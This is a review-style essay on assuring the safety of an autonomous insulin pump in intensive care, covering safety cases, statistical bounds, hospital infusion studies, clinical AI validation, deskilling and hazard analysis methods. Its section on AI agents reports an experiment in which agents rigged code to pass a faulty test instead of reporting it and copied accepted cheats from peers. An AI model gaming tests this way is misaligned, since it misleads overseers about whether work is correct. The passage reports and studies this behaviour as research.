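They also describe a way to tell a faulty product from a faulty specification. If one manufacturer's cars have too many accidents, the fault probably lies with that manufacturer. If every manufacturer's cars do, the shared technical specifications may need to change. But an operator still has to decide whether a month with more accidents reflects a real change or chance.

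Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse what makes safety arguments about AI uncertain. In reflective assurance, the safety case openly states how weak or strong each claim is. With invented figures, part of one for the pump might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The pump stops the insulin within six minutes of a reading below 5 mmol/L | 10,000 bench tests without a failure | Strong, for this software version |
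| The sensor reading is close to the true level | Laboratory checks on 200 patients | Moderate, because few had a glucose drip in the same vein |
| Nurses record a stopped feed within ten minutes | Six weeks of observation on one unit | Weak, because it predates the pump |
| The pump seriously harms fewer than 1 patient in 10,000 | 1,300 patients with no known serious harm | Very weak, because the data support only 1 in 430 |

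A conventional safety case could present all four claims with equal confidence. The hospital can use the grades to decide what to monitor first, here late entries and patient harm. However, the people who assign the grades may want the pump approved, which could lead them to grade generously.

### How many clean decisions are enough

The last row of that table uses the same rule of thumb as the earlier example of 200 infusions without harm. If each decision has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of n independent decisions without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 30,000 decisions without harm. If one decision causes harm, the requirement rises to about 47,000 decisions.

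The result depends heavily on what the hospital counts. Suppose the 16-bed unit in the SAM study ran a pump at every bed all year and treated all 1,300 of its patients with one:

| Unit of counting | Time to reach 30,000 | What a rate of 1 in 10,000 would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions, one every five minutes | About a week | 168 harmful decisions a year |
| Days of treatment | 5 years | One harmful day every 20 months |
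| Patients | 23 years | One harmed patient every 8 years |

The 12 decisions the pump makes for a patient in an hour are not independent, because they share a sensor, a line and a nurse. If the sensor is contaminated, all 12 may be wrong. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise 30,000 decisions without harm after one week, but the figure would be weak evidence of safety. Counting patients instead of decisions comes closer to independence, though patients on the same short-staffed night still share a risk.

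An update makes the count harder to use, because the old decisions are evidence about the old software. If the manufacturer updates the pump every three months and the count restarts each time, the unit never gets beyond 325 patients, which supports a bound of only about 1 in 108. Engineers can try to keep some of the old evidence by running the new version on recorded data. A patient's old result should still apply if both versions choose the same dose throughout treatment, but it doesn't if they differ, since a different dose would have changed what happened next. Burton and McDermid list how to avoid a full recheck after every change as an unsolved problem.

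A change in practice has the same effect as a software update, but no new version number marks it. If the unit adopts a new feeding routine in March, data from its January and February patients provide little evidence of how well the pump works with the new routine. The hospital should therefore log changes in staffing, feeding and record-keeping next to the software versions.

Pooling data from a hundred similar units would help, because together they would treat 32,500 patients in three months, enough for a bound of 1 in 10,000 between updates. But one unit where agency nurses have no login could go unnoticed in the pooled figure. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap. A hospital needs pooled data to estimate rare harm and local checks to find out whether the estimate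 applies to its own wards.

### The SOTEC interviews

People who work with healthcare AI share many of these concerns. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) draws on 40 interviews with 35 people between August 2019 and August 2021, including 17 regulators and standard-setters, seven technology developers, six clinicians and three healthcare managers. Macrae analysed the interviews with SOTEC, a framework he had built from 48 public reports on the fatal 2018 crash of an Uber self-driving car. The name stands for structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with knowledge) and cultural sources of risk.

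The study pairs 25 patterns of risk with 25 of resilience. Several bear directly on revising a specification:

- **Learning lag.** Developers change a system faster than anyone can learn from its use. One regulator worried that a device might change with every patient, in which case no version would ever have a clean record of more than one patient.
- **Hazard masking.** Technical features hide a danger. One developer warned that neural networks can be highly confident and wrong, so a rule that calls a human only when confidence is low will miss some errors.
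- **Autonomy reliance.** A service comes to depend on the AI and loses the staff or skills to work without it. The hospital then can't easily withdraw a system that monitoring has shown to be unsafe.
- **Insensitivity to experience.** Staff fail to notice or investigate what early problems reveal. One clinician's rule of thumb was to keep auditing 10% of images.

A 10% audit would soon expose a common error but not a rare one. Each error has a 10% chance of being in the sample, so the hospital would have a 90% chance of finding at least one only after 22 had occurred. An audit that also picked out unusual cases, such as patients whose insulin needs had doubled overnight, would probably do better.

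The interviews show what problems experienced people worry about, but not how often those problems occur. Many of the resilience patterns also come close to just stating the opposite of a risk. "Learning capacity", for example, means having enough people and time to learn from each change. That is a sensible aim, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many updates a year it can handle.

### Who bears the cost of learning

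The first patients on the pump take a risk so that later ones can benefit. If the pump seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the hospital will on average treat about 1,000 patients before the first injury. Silent trials don't remove the problem entirely. *Transforming sepsis management* notes that they complicate informed consent, since the AI may produce a useful warning that no clinician sees. For example, a silent pump might predict a dangerous low without alerting the nurse, who is at another bed.

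Manual infusion harms patients too, so delaying a safer pump can also harm patients, as defenders of learning in use point out, but nobody knows in advance that the pump will be safer. A stronger argument for learning in use is that a hospital can learn from events that come before injury. Blood sugar below 4 mmol/L is far more common than brain damage, so a rise in such readings would show up sooner. During a silent trial, an independent clinician could watch the output and intervene in an emergency, though this would slightly confound the result.

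### Late or missing outcomes

All these counts depend on the hospital finding out about harm. A manager in Macrae's study described a case in which AI clears a patient as normal and the patient returns six months later with something that was obviously there. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that directly monitoring outcomes requires reliable data on what happened to patients, which hospitals often lack.

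Undetected harm makes a clean record look better than it is. If staff detect only a fraction r of harmful events, the upper bound on the rate of harm after n clean cases becomes 3/(r × n). A bound of 1 in 10,000 then requires 60,000 clean cases instead of 30,000 if staff detect half of the harmful events, and 300,000 if they detect one in ten. The hospital can estimate r by thoroughly following up a random sample of cases. Harm from insulin is fairly easy to detect because low blood sugar usually appears in a blood test within minutes, but brain injury in a sedated patient can still go unnoticed for days.

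### Treatment that hides the errors

The pump's own effects can also make its mistakes hard to see. Suppose the pump predicts a dangerous low and calls the nurse, who gives glucose, and the low never comes. The record looks the same whether the nurse prevented a real emergency or responded to a false alarm. The pump might also give too much insulin and then warn the nurse in time to correct it, and a chart of average readings would still show good control. Retraining the software on such records could lead it to treat correct warnings as false alarms.

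Counting treatments as well as readings would reveal part of this. If nurses gave rescue glucose to 2% of patients before the hospital introduced the pump and to 6% afterwards, the hospital should investigate even if the number of low readings had not changed. To separate cause from coincidence, *AI as an intervention* recommends judging AI by its effect on patients, as researchers judge a treatment. It recommends silent trials and causal analysis of past data before an expensive randomised trial.

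A hospital group could randomly assign some units to get the alarm 20 minutes before a predicted episode of low blood glucose, and others 30 minutes before. This avoids switching off the alarms for half the patients, which would be unethical. If the earlier alarm led to more doses of rescue glucose but no fewer episodes, many of the extra treatments were probably unnecessary.

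## How well written contexts match hospital practice

Hospitals would need less monitoring if engineers could describe a ward accurately before a pump arrived, and if the description stayed accurate afterwards. Supporters of detailed specification think careful work can make the description accurate enough. Resilience engineers doubt it, because staff constantly adjust their work and will adjust to the pump as well. Nobody has tested either view on an autonomous pump, but there is considerable evidence on infusions without AI and on simpler AI systems in working hospitals.

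### What observers found at the bedside

Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, studied 16 English hospital trusts between April 2015 and December 2016. In each trust, two staff observers, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, compared running infusions with the prescription and the trust's policy. They checked 2,008 infusions in 1,326 patients. Minor or deliberate deviations counted as discrepancies, and those with more potential for harm counted as errors.

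| Finding | Share of infusions |
|---|---|
| At least one discrepancy | 53.0% |
| At least one error | 11.5% |
| A potentially harmful error | 1.1% |
| Missing or faulty record of giving the infusion | 16.6% |
| Rate different from the prescribed one | 7.6% |
| No valid order for the infusion | 3.8% |

None of the errors seemed likely to lengthen a hospital stay or do lasting harm.

The most common deviation was a missing or incorrect label on the tubing, which affected 26.8% of infusions but would not change a pump's dosing. Critical care, where the insulin pump would be used, had a below-average error rate of 7.0%.

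A resilience engineer can reply that a context copied from hospital policy would have been wrong for about half of all infusions. Some deviations were also useful adjustments of the kind FRAM describes. Nurses started fluids when no doctor was free to prescribe them, and gave the right treatment when the prescription contained a mistake. In one case, however, a doctor had deliberately prescribed an antibiotic over three hours because the patient's kidneys were working poorly. The nurses assumed this was a mistake and gave it over the usual three to five minutes.

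Gravity infusions, which run without a pump, made up 8% of all infusions but about 31% of the rate errors. Buying more pumps might therefore have prevented more errors than describing the work better, which gives some support to Leveson's side too.

For an autonomous pump, the 16.6% with a missing or faulty record is probably the most worrying figure, because the pump relies on the record for information about other drugs. If that share applied in intensive care and the faults were independent, a patient with six infusions would have a 66% chance of at least one faulty record, and a patient with twelve an 89% chance. The true figures are probably lower, since faults cluster in particular hospitals, and many of the faults would be trivial. Even so, an engineer could not safely write "the record lists every drug the patient is receiving" into the pump's ODM.

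The smart pumps in the study provide a small test of a written context, the drug library, which lists the drugs and dose limits that the hospital expects a pump to need. The library had no suitable entry for a third of the 640 infusions on smart pumps. When it had one, staff used it 84% of the time. Error rates were almost the same with smart pumps (10.3%) as with other pumps (10.8%). This comparison may understate the benefit of smart pumps, because the observers saw only infusions that were already running and would have missed any mistake a pump had caught earlier.

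Error rates also varied between trusts, from 2.7% to 24.4%. With about 125 infusions per trust on average, chance alone would put nearly all the rates between 6% and 17%, so some of the difference is probably real, though each trust's observers may also have judged differently. Discrepancy rates ranged from 13.5% to 100%, partly because some trusts had much stricter policies, including requirements their own staff didn't know about. A manufacturer's description of any one of these trusts would not fit all 16.

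### The same software in another hospital

Prediction software provides a more direct test, because developers build a model on data from a few hospitals and other hospitals then use it. Epic, a US company with about two-fifths of the inpatient market for electronic records, offers several such models. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined 22 studies of how these models performed for customers, covering more than 2.3 million patients, and compared the models' AUC scores.

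| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Pooled figure from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The deterioration model still performed well on average, but the sepsis model did not. In nine hospitals in one US network, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that, at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

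Those results are now mostly out of date. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 2, which came out in November 2022 and uses a different kind of algorithm that hospitals train on their own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, starting when each system switched to it. Version 1 kept running silently so they could compare the two. Version 2 had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1.

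This is encouraging for engineers who think a context can be described well enough, as long as the description is local. But version 2 changed the algorithm as well as the training data, and all four health systems had retrained it, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from local data.

Hospitals still needed different alert thresholds after retraining. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to raise alerts at a score of 14 and another at 37. If the first had used the second's threshold, it would have missed many more cases.

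The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases in one health system and 30.1% in another. Whether the model can score them reliably depends on how quickly the hospital takes and tests blood, a routine that few people would think of as part of a prediction model.

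A model can also become outdated in the hospital where it started. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* defines this drift as a decline in performance over time, for example because the patients' data change. Sebin and Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a model used across US veterans' hospitals that raised more false alarms over time, and a kidney injury model that improved after an update. But hospitals don't always adopt improvements. In August 2025, nearly three years after version 2 of the sepsis model came out, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

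### Following the advice

An accurate model can still do harm if clinicians trust it when it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. Sebin and Sebin describe a randomised study in which 457 clinicians made diagnoses with help from AI. When the researchers gave the AI a systematic bias, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy.

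Experience may help clinicians work with AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee radiologists read simulated breast scans alongside an AI's estimate of the cancer risk. They chose the right next step in 84.0% of cases when the estimate was correct and in 67.3% when the researchers had made it wrong. Diagnostic accuracy fell among the junior trainees but stayed stable among the advanced ones. A newly qualified nurse and an experienced one would both satisfy a pump specification that requires "a nurse" to supervise.

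These experiments used planted errors, and evidence from working clinics looks less alarming. In 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found that a language model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8%). Clinicians kept some of this advice out of the final notes, but 67 harmful recommendations reached them. In another 118 consultations, the existing risk was fully dealt with. A later trial randomised 9,691 patients in clusters and found no significant difference in the rate of treatment failure at 14 days, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to the AI.

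Sebin and Sebin use the Kenyan results to argue for measuring bad advice, clinicians' use of it and patients' outcomes separately. This seems right, because under a specification that covered only the advice, evaluators would have recorded a 7.8% failure rate and learned little about what happened to patients.

AI has also improved care in real workflows. The strongest evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen as a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that randomised trials consistently show doctors find more adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, when they use AI. They also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures. Nobody yet knows whether the extra detection prevents cancer deaths.

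Wong and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which an early warning system for sepsis in an emergency department helped patients get antibiotics sooner. The warnings went to pharmacists as well as prescribers. The written context should therefore state who receives an alert and whether they can act on it, as well as the model's accuracy.

### Losing the skill to take over

The insulin pump's safety depends on nurses who can still control blood sugar by hand. A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, raised the worry that such skills can fade quickly. It examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland had done without AI. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards, when they used AI for other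 patients.

The study had no control group, so changes in patient mix or season could explain some of the fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

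| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found neither a lasting gain nor a loss of skill once the doctors no longer had the AI.

This result weakens the Polish finding but doesn't overturn it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, only slightly smaller than the Polish one. AI mainly helps doctors find very small polyps, so a count that started at 5 mm could have missed a loss of skill at spotting those. Three of the inexperienced doctors did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. The order of the phases wasn't random, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

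AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, linked training with AI to better performance later, but they studied only six doctors. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (2025) reports that trainees at a single centre found adenomas in 51.5% of procedures with AI and 27.2% without it, but the study was not randomised and only 33 of the trainees' procedures used AI.

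A doctor using colonoscopy AI still steers the camera, looks at the screen and decides what to remove. A nurse supervising an autonomous pump would almost never adjust insulin, so the colonoscopy studies may well understate how much skill the nurse would lose. The assumption that a nurse can take over could be true when the engineers write it but false a year later, because nurses would lose that skill by relying on the pump.

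### Alerts and workarounds

Staff also adapt to the number of alerts. Staff using version 2 of the sepsis model to catch cases within the next 12 hours would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each real case. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false. Sebin and Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. Having someone else sort the alerts first can spare doctors, but it moves the work to other staff.

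The number of alerts depends on how people work as well as on the software. Jeffries, Salema and colleagues interviewed 20 prescribers in nine English general practices about pop-up warnings (*Using sociotechnical theory to understand medication safety work in primary care*, 2023). One doctor worked at two sites of the same practice. The first had reviewed patients' drugs regularly for years, so few warnings appeared there. The second had high staff turnover and many more warnings. An engineer who measured the alert load at the first site would have written the wrong figure for the second, although both had the same software.

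Whether anyone reads an alert depends on when it appears. One doctor interviewed by Jeffries and colleagues saw most alerts while signing 60 repeat prescriptions with no patient in the room, and tended to let minor ones go. Other prescribers overrode warnings deliberately, for example because leaving a patient's epileptic seizures untreated could be more dangerous than the drug. A log of overrides would not distinguish between these two responses. Because the study relied on interviews and did not observe prescribers at work, it can't show how common each response was.

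Workarounds can make a written context wrong even when nobody changes the AI. Some nurses in the infusion study stopped an infusion when a patient left the ward for tests, because otherwise a nurse would have had to go too. If a nurse did this with a glucose infusion, an insulin pump that travelled with the patient could keep dosing for glucose the patient was no longer receiving. Jabin observes that a digital fault often shows up later and in a different place from where it began, so the person who notices it may lack the information to trace it. A nurse in the scanning department might find that the patient's blood sugar was low without knowing that a ward nurse had stopped the glucose.

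### Predictions that change the outcome

AI can also change the outcomes it was trained to predict. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and look more accurate as a result.

In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer and wants to treat fewer people. It builds a model that correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most. With invented figures for 100 patients of each kind, the results might be:

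| Policy | Slow-growing: alive after six months | Fast-growing: alive after six months | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 70 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC improves because the two groups have moved further apart. The new policy would meet a specification that required the AUC to stay at or above its original level.

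The opposite can happen when a model works, just as a nurse's prompt treatment could make the pump's correct warnings look like false alarms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the simple setting they analyse, a model whose predicted risks match outcomes both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If patients with a predicted risk of 40% still come to harm 40% of the time after doctors start acting on the prediction, acting on it has made no difference.

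Doctors in intensive care can intervene at any point between a model's prediction and the outcome. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) suggests that this may be one reason why few prognostic models are in use there and evidence of their benefit is scarce.

The sepsis study has a similar problem. Its definition of sepsis required an order for a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, and the patient might then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They also note that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and that version 1 had already been raising alerts, so the effect was probably smaller than with an entirely new system.

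If an engineer wrote the insulin pump's context from records of manual infusions, it would not match hospital practice even on the pump's first day of use, because the pump changes both how insulin is dosed and how doses are checked.

### AI agents that copy one another

Hospitals that use several AI systems would have to include each system in the contexts of the others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. The instructions required agents to report such a problem and forbade them to write code just to pass the test.

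Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read their teammates' submissions. When those submissions were all honest, 4% cheated, but when they included a cheat marked "accepted", 94% did. Rejection helped, but even when an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one among the submissions still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

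An honest agent's warning reduced cheating much more if it came before the system accepted the cheat. With the warning, the cheating rate was 20% when the cheat had no label and 82% when it was marked accepted. The rate also differed between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The study has limited bearing on hospitals. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and most of the agents ran on one model. The habit also did not always last, since none of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Some hospital devices, such as an insulin pump that doses from a sensor and a protocol, also have no teammates' work to copy.

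The result is more relevant to language-model agents that write notes or process orders in a shared record. Suppose the record system accepts a feeding entry whenever every box is filled in. An agent with no current information might copy the last feeding rate, and other agents might then copy the method. Nobody has shown that this happens in hospitals, but the experiments show that an agent tested alone can behave very differently in a group. The context for such an agent should therefore list the other agents whose work it can read and explain how the hospital checks entries before the record accepts them.

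### Which systems the evidence covers

These studies cover very different kinds of AI. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025), in *INSYTE*, offer a way to compare them, with a score from 0 to 5 on each of eight dimensions:

- **Design.** Underspecification is how far the system works without explicit rules, and adaptiveness is how well it copes with uncertainty and change.
- **Functionality.** Breadth is the range of tasks, and depth is how complex each task is.
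- **Operating environment.** Diversity is how many kinds of thing the environment contains and how much they interact, and dynamism is how fast and how much it changes.
- **Independence.** The system may be independent of human intervention, of human oversight or of both.

Three of these distinguish the systems in this section fairly well. The scores are rough estimates based on the published descriptions of each level.

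| System | Underspecification | Breadth | Independence from intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart pump with a drug library | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sepsis model or colonoscopy AI | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Language model in the Kenyan clinics | 4 | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Vaid's programming agents | 4 or 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Autonomous insulin pump | 1 to 3, depending on its design | 1 | 3 |

All the medical evidence comes from systems at level 1 or 2 for independence, where a person decides what to do with the output. The insulin pump would act by itself between syringe changes and handovers. Results from the less independent systems probably understate how much an inaccurate context matters for the pump, because a clinician who reads a sepsis alert can notice that it doesn't fit the patient. With the pump, the greater danger from over-reliance would be that nobody looks at its decision at all, rather than that a nurse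 accepts a bad recommendation.

Porter and colleagues' INSYTE framework scores only the part of the environment that a system can detect, which is a weakness for this purpose. A pump with no information about feeding would score lower for diversity than one connected to the feeding pump, although both are on the same ward and the unconnected pump is more likely to face a situation it can't handle. Sixteen researchers and practitioners tried the framework to see whether it was usable and useful, but they did not test whether its scores predict safety. INSYTE is best used to describe what a study covered, and the engineer still needs a separate list of what the system can't detect.

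### A study that could settle the question

None of these studies wrote down a context beforehand and later checked whether it was still true. A trial could do this in intensive care units that are about to receive new pumps. Engineers would write the context from policies and interviews with managers in half of the units, and after several weeks of watching the work in the other half. Each team would have to quantify its assumptions, for example that nurses record 95% of stopped feeds within ten minutes.

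The trial would also randomly assign units to get the pumps now or a year later. Observers who did not know how the engineers had written each context would check the assumptions in every unit before the first pumps arrived, after three months and after a year. The units still waiting for pumps are needed for comparison because wards change even without new pumps. If prompt recording declined equally in both groups, the pumps would not be the cause.

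To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 90%, the researchers would need about 430 stopped feeds in each group if every feed were independent. Feeds in the same unit tend to be alike because they involve the same nurses and computers. With 20 feeds per unit and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number has to rise by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 840 feeds, or 42 units, in each group. Serious harm is much rarer and would take far more patients to measure, so the main result would have to be the share of assumptions that held. The researchers could still investigate every serious incident to find out whether its cause was in the written context.

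Hospitals already install smart pumps that exchange data with patient records, so researchers could test the method on those before an autonomous pump is available. However, staff might adapt differently to a pump that makes its own decisions.

If the contexts based on observation still held after a year, and few incidents came from anything they had left out, engineers would have good reason to put most of their effort into describing the ward. If those contexts were accurate at first but became inaccurate after the pumps arrived, hospitals should put more effort into revising them in use. If watching the work produced contexts no more accurate than those based on policy, the direct link between the feeding pump and the insulin pump would be a better use of effort than further description.

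## Whether the analysis methods find the hazards that matter

A specification can only cover hazards that somebody has found, and each school claims its method finds hazards the others miss. Hagiwara and colleagues, for example, rate several methods on how explicitly they model interaction between people and AI. They give STPA, the control-based method they used, the top rating and HAZOP a middling one. But they ran only STPA, so the ratings describe what the methods are designed to cover, not the hazards analysts found with them.

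In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), analysts pair each part of a system with a guideword. *A framework for synthesis of safety justification for digitally enabled healthcare services* (Despotou, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of pairing "prescription order" with "wrong". The analysts then ask whether a prescription order could be wrong and what would follow.

### Three analyses of the same infusions

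The SAM project applied FRAM, SHERPA and bow-tie analysis to the same infusion scenarios. FRAM models work as linked functions. The project did the bow-tie analysis under the NHS clinical safety standards, which require manufacturers and hospitals to manage the risks of health software.

SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) starts from a hierarchical task analysis. For an insulin infusion, the analysis might divide the overall goal into checking the patient, loading the syringe, programming the pump and monitoring blood sugar. It would then divide programming the pump into entering the concentration, entering the rate and pressing start. At each level, a plan gives the order of the steps and any conditions, such as repeating the blood sugar check every hour.

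For each step at the bottom of the hierarchy, the analyst goes through a checklist of errors, such as leaving the step out, doing it too late or doing it to the wrong object. For each plausible error, the analyst records the consequence, whether a later step would catch it, how likely it is and what might prevent it.

A bow-tie is a diagram with one dangerous event in the middle, such as "the patient receives too much insulin". The causes are on the left, each with the barriers that should stop it from leading to the event. The possible consequences are on the right, with the barriers that should limit the harm.

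The three methods focus on different problems. In the table, the FRAM example comes from the project's published analysis, and the other two examples are illustrative.

| Method | Issue it brings out | Why the other methods tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| FRAM | A nurse who double-checks a colleague's infusion has to leave another patient | Nobody makes an error, and no barrier fails |
| SHERPA | A nurse enters the right rate on the wrong pump | The FRAM team deliberately set such slips aside, and a bow-tie may show only "wrong rate" |
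| Bow-tie | The glucose for treating a dangerous low is in a locked room down the corridor | It matters only after the infusion has gone wrong, which an analysis of giving insulin may not cover |

These are tendencies, because an experienced nurse might mention the locked room during any of the three analyses.

### Why such comparisons are weak

Analysts who apply the same method to the same system often produce different lists of hazards, which researchers call the evaluator effect. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) cites a test in which two groups analysed the same process with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, a team lists the ways each step could fail and scores the risk of each. The groups drew similar maps of the process, but only a few risks appeared on both lists. A study with one team per method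 therefore can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the team.

Using the same team for every method creates a different problem, because people remember what they found in the first analysis when they do the second. The results also depend on who takes part. A nurse who had once seen a syringe empty itself into a patient would probably raise that danger under any method. SAM's FRAM analysis relied on just three clinicians.

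Researchers also have no list of true hazards to score the results against, so they tend to count the hazards found. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies and shows how little these counts mean. Among FMEA studies of the ordinary patient pathway, the number of hazards ranged from 11 to 216, partly because some teams divided the work more finely. One team applied both FMEA and STPA to the same radiosurgery service. It listed 132 failure modes with FMEA, and 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them with STPA. STPA therefore produced either fewer hazards than FMEA or more than three times as many, depending on whether one counts the actions or the scenarios.

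Risk scores are no more consistent. In another study in the review, using the same threshold, one site rated 22 of its 135 failure modes as high-risk and a second rated 110 of its 146. The second site may have been more dangerous, or its staff may have scored more harshly.

### What side-by-side studies found

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) came closest to a fair test of STPA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided 21 students into three groups, and each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis once each, on different systems (a train door, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning). Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it.

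| Method | Share of all safety requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which usually means the share of true items found, but here it means each method's share of what the students reported, so the three figures add up to 100%. The experiment therefore gives no information about overlap between the methods or about requirements that all the groups missed. Each group also merged its members' work into one list, so the comparison rests on nine lists rather than 21 independent results.

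Other comparisons reach different conclusions. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, a method that considers how each function could fail. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found that the two methods gave similar results for a car's collision avoidance system. However, the STPA results came from an earlier study by some of the same researchers, and what they learned then could have made the FMEA results more like the STPA results.

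The best comparison from health care is by Potts and colleagues, who studied a London service where pharmacists manage patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two matched groups of staff analysed the service on the same day, one using a health care version of FMEA (HFMEA) and the other using SWIFT, a quicker method based on "what if" questions.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 5 | 5 |
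| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly on the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

None of the 12 risks that the HFMEA group rated highest had a full match on the SWIFT list. Deciding what counted as a match was difficult, and the two researchers who compared the lists agreed only moderately at first.

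Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate the total number of risks, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from the share of marked fish in a second catch. With partial matches counted as half, the HFMEA group found 37% of the risks on the SWIFT list. If the 72 risks it found were also 37% of all risks, the total would be 72/0.37, or about 195. A more exact formula gives 190. Together the groups found about 110 different risks, which leaves about 80 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that every risk is equally easy to find, and obvious risks are more likely to appear on both lists.

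Some of the missing risks were important. Earlier investigations of incidents in the service had identified communication with GPs as a major problem, but both lists largely omitted it. Both groups had worked from the same hierarchical task analysis, which covered only the work under the service's own control. The HFMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set this aside because it did not fit the structure.

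What the task analysis includes may therefore matter more than which method is used. If the insulin pump's task analysis started when the nurse picked up the syringe, analysts using either SHERPA or FMEA would probably miss that a feed can restart hours late while the patient waits for an X-ray. None of these comparisons included FRAM, whose results would be even harder to count because they are mostly links between functions.

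### Hazard analysis with language models

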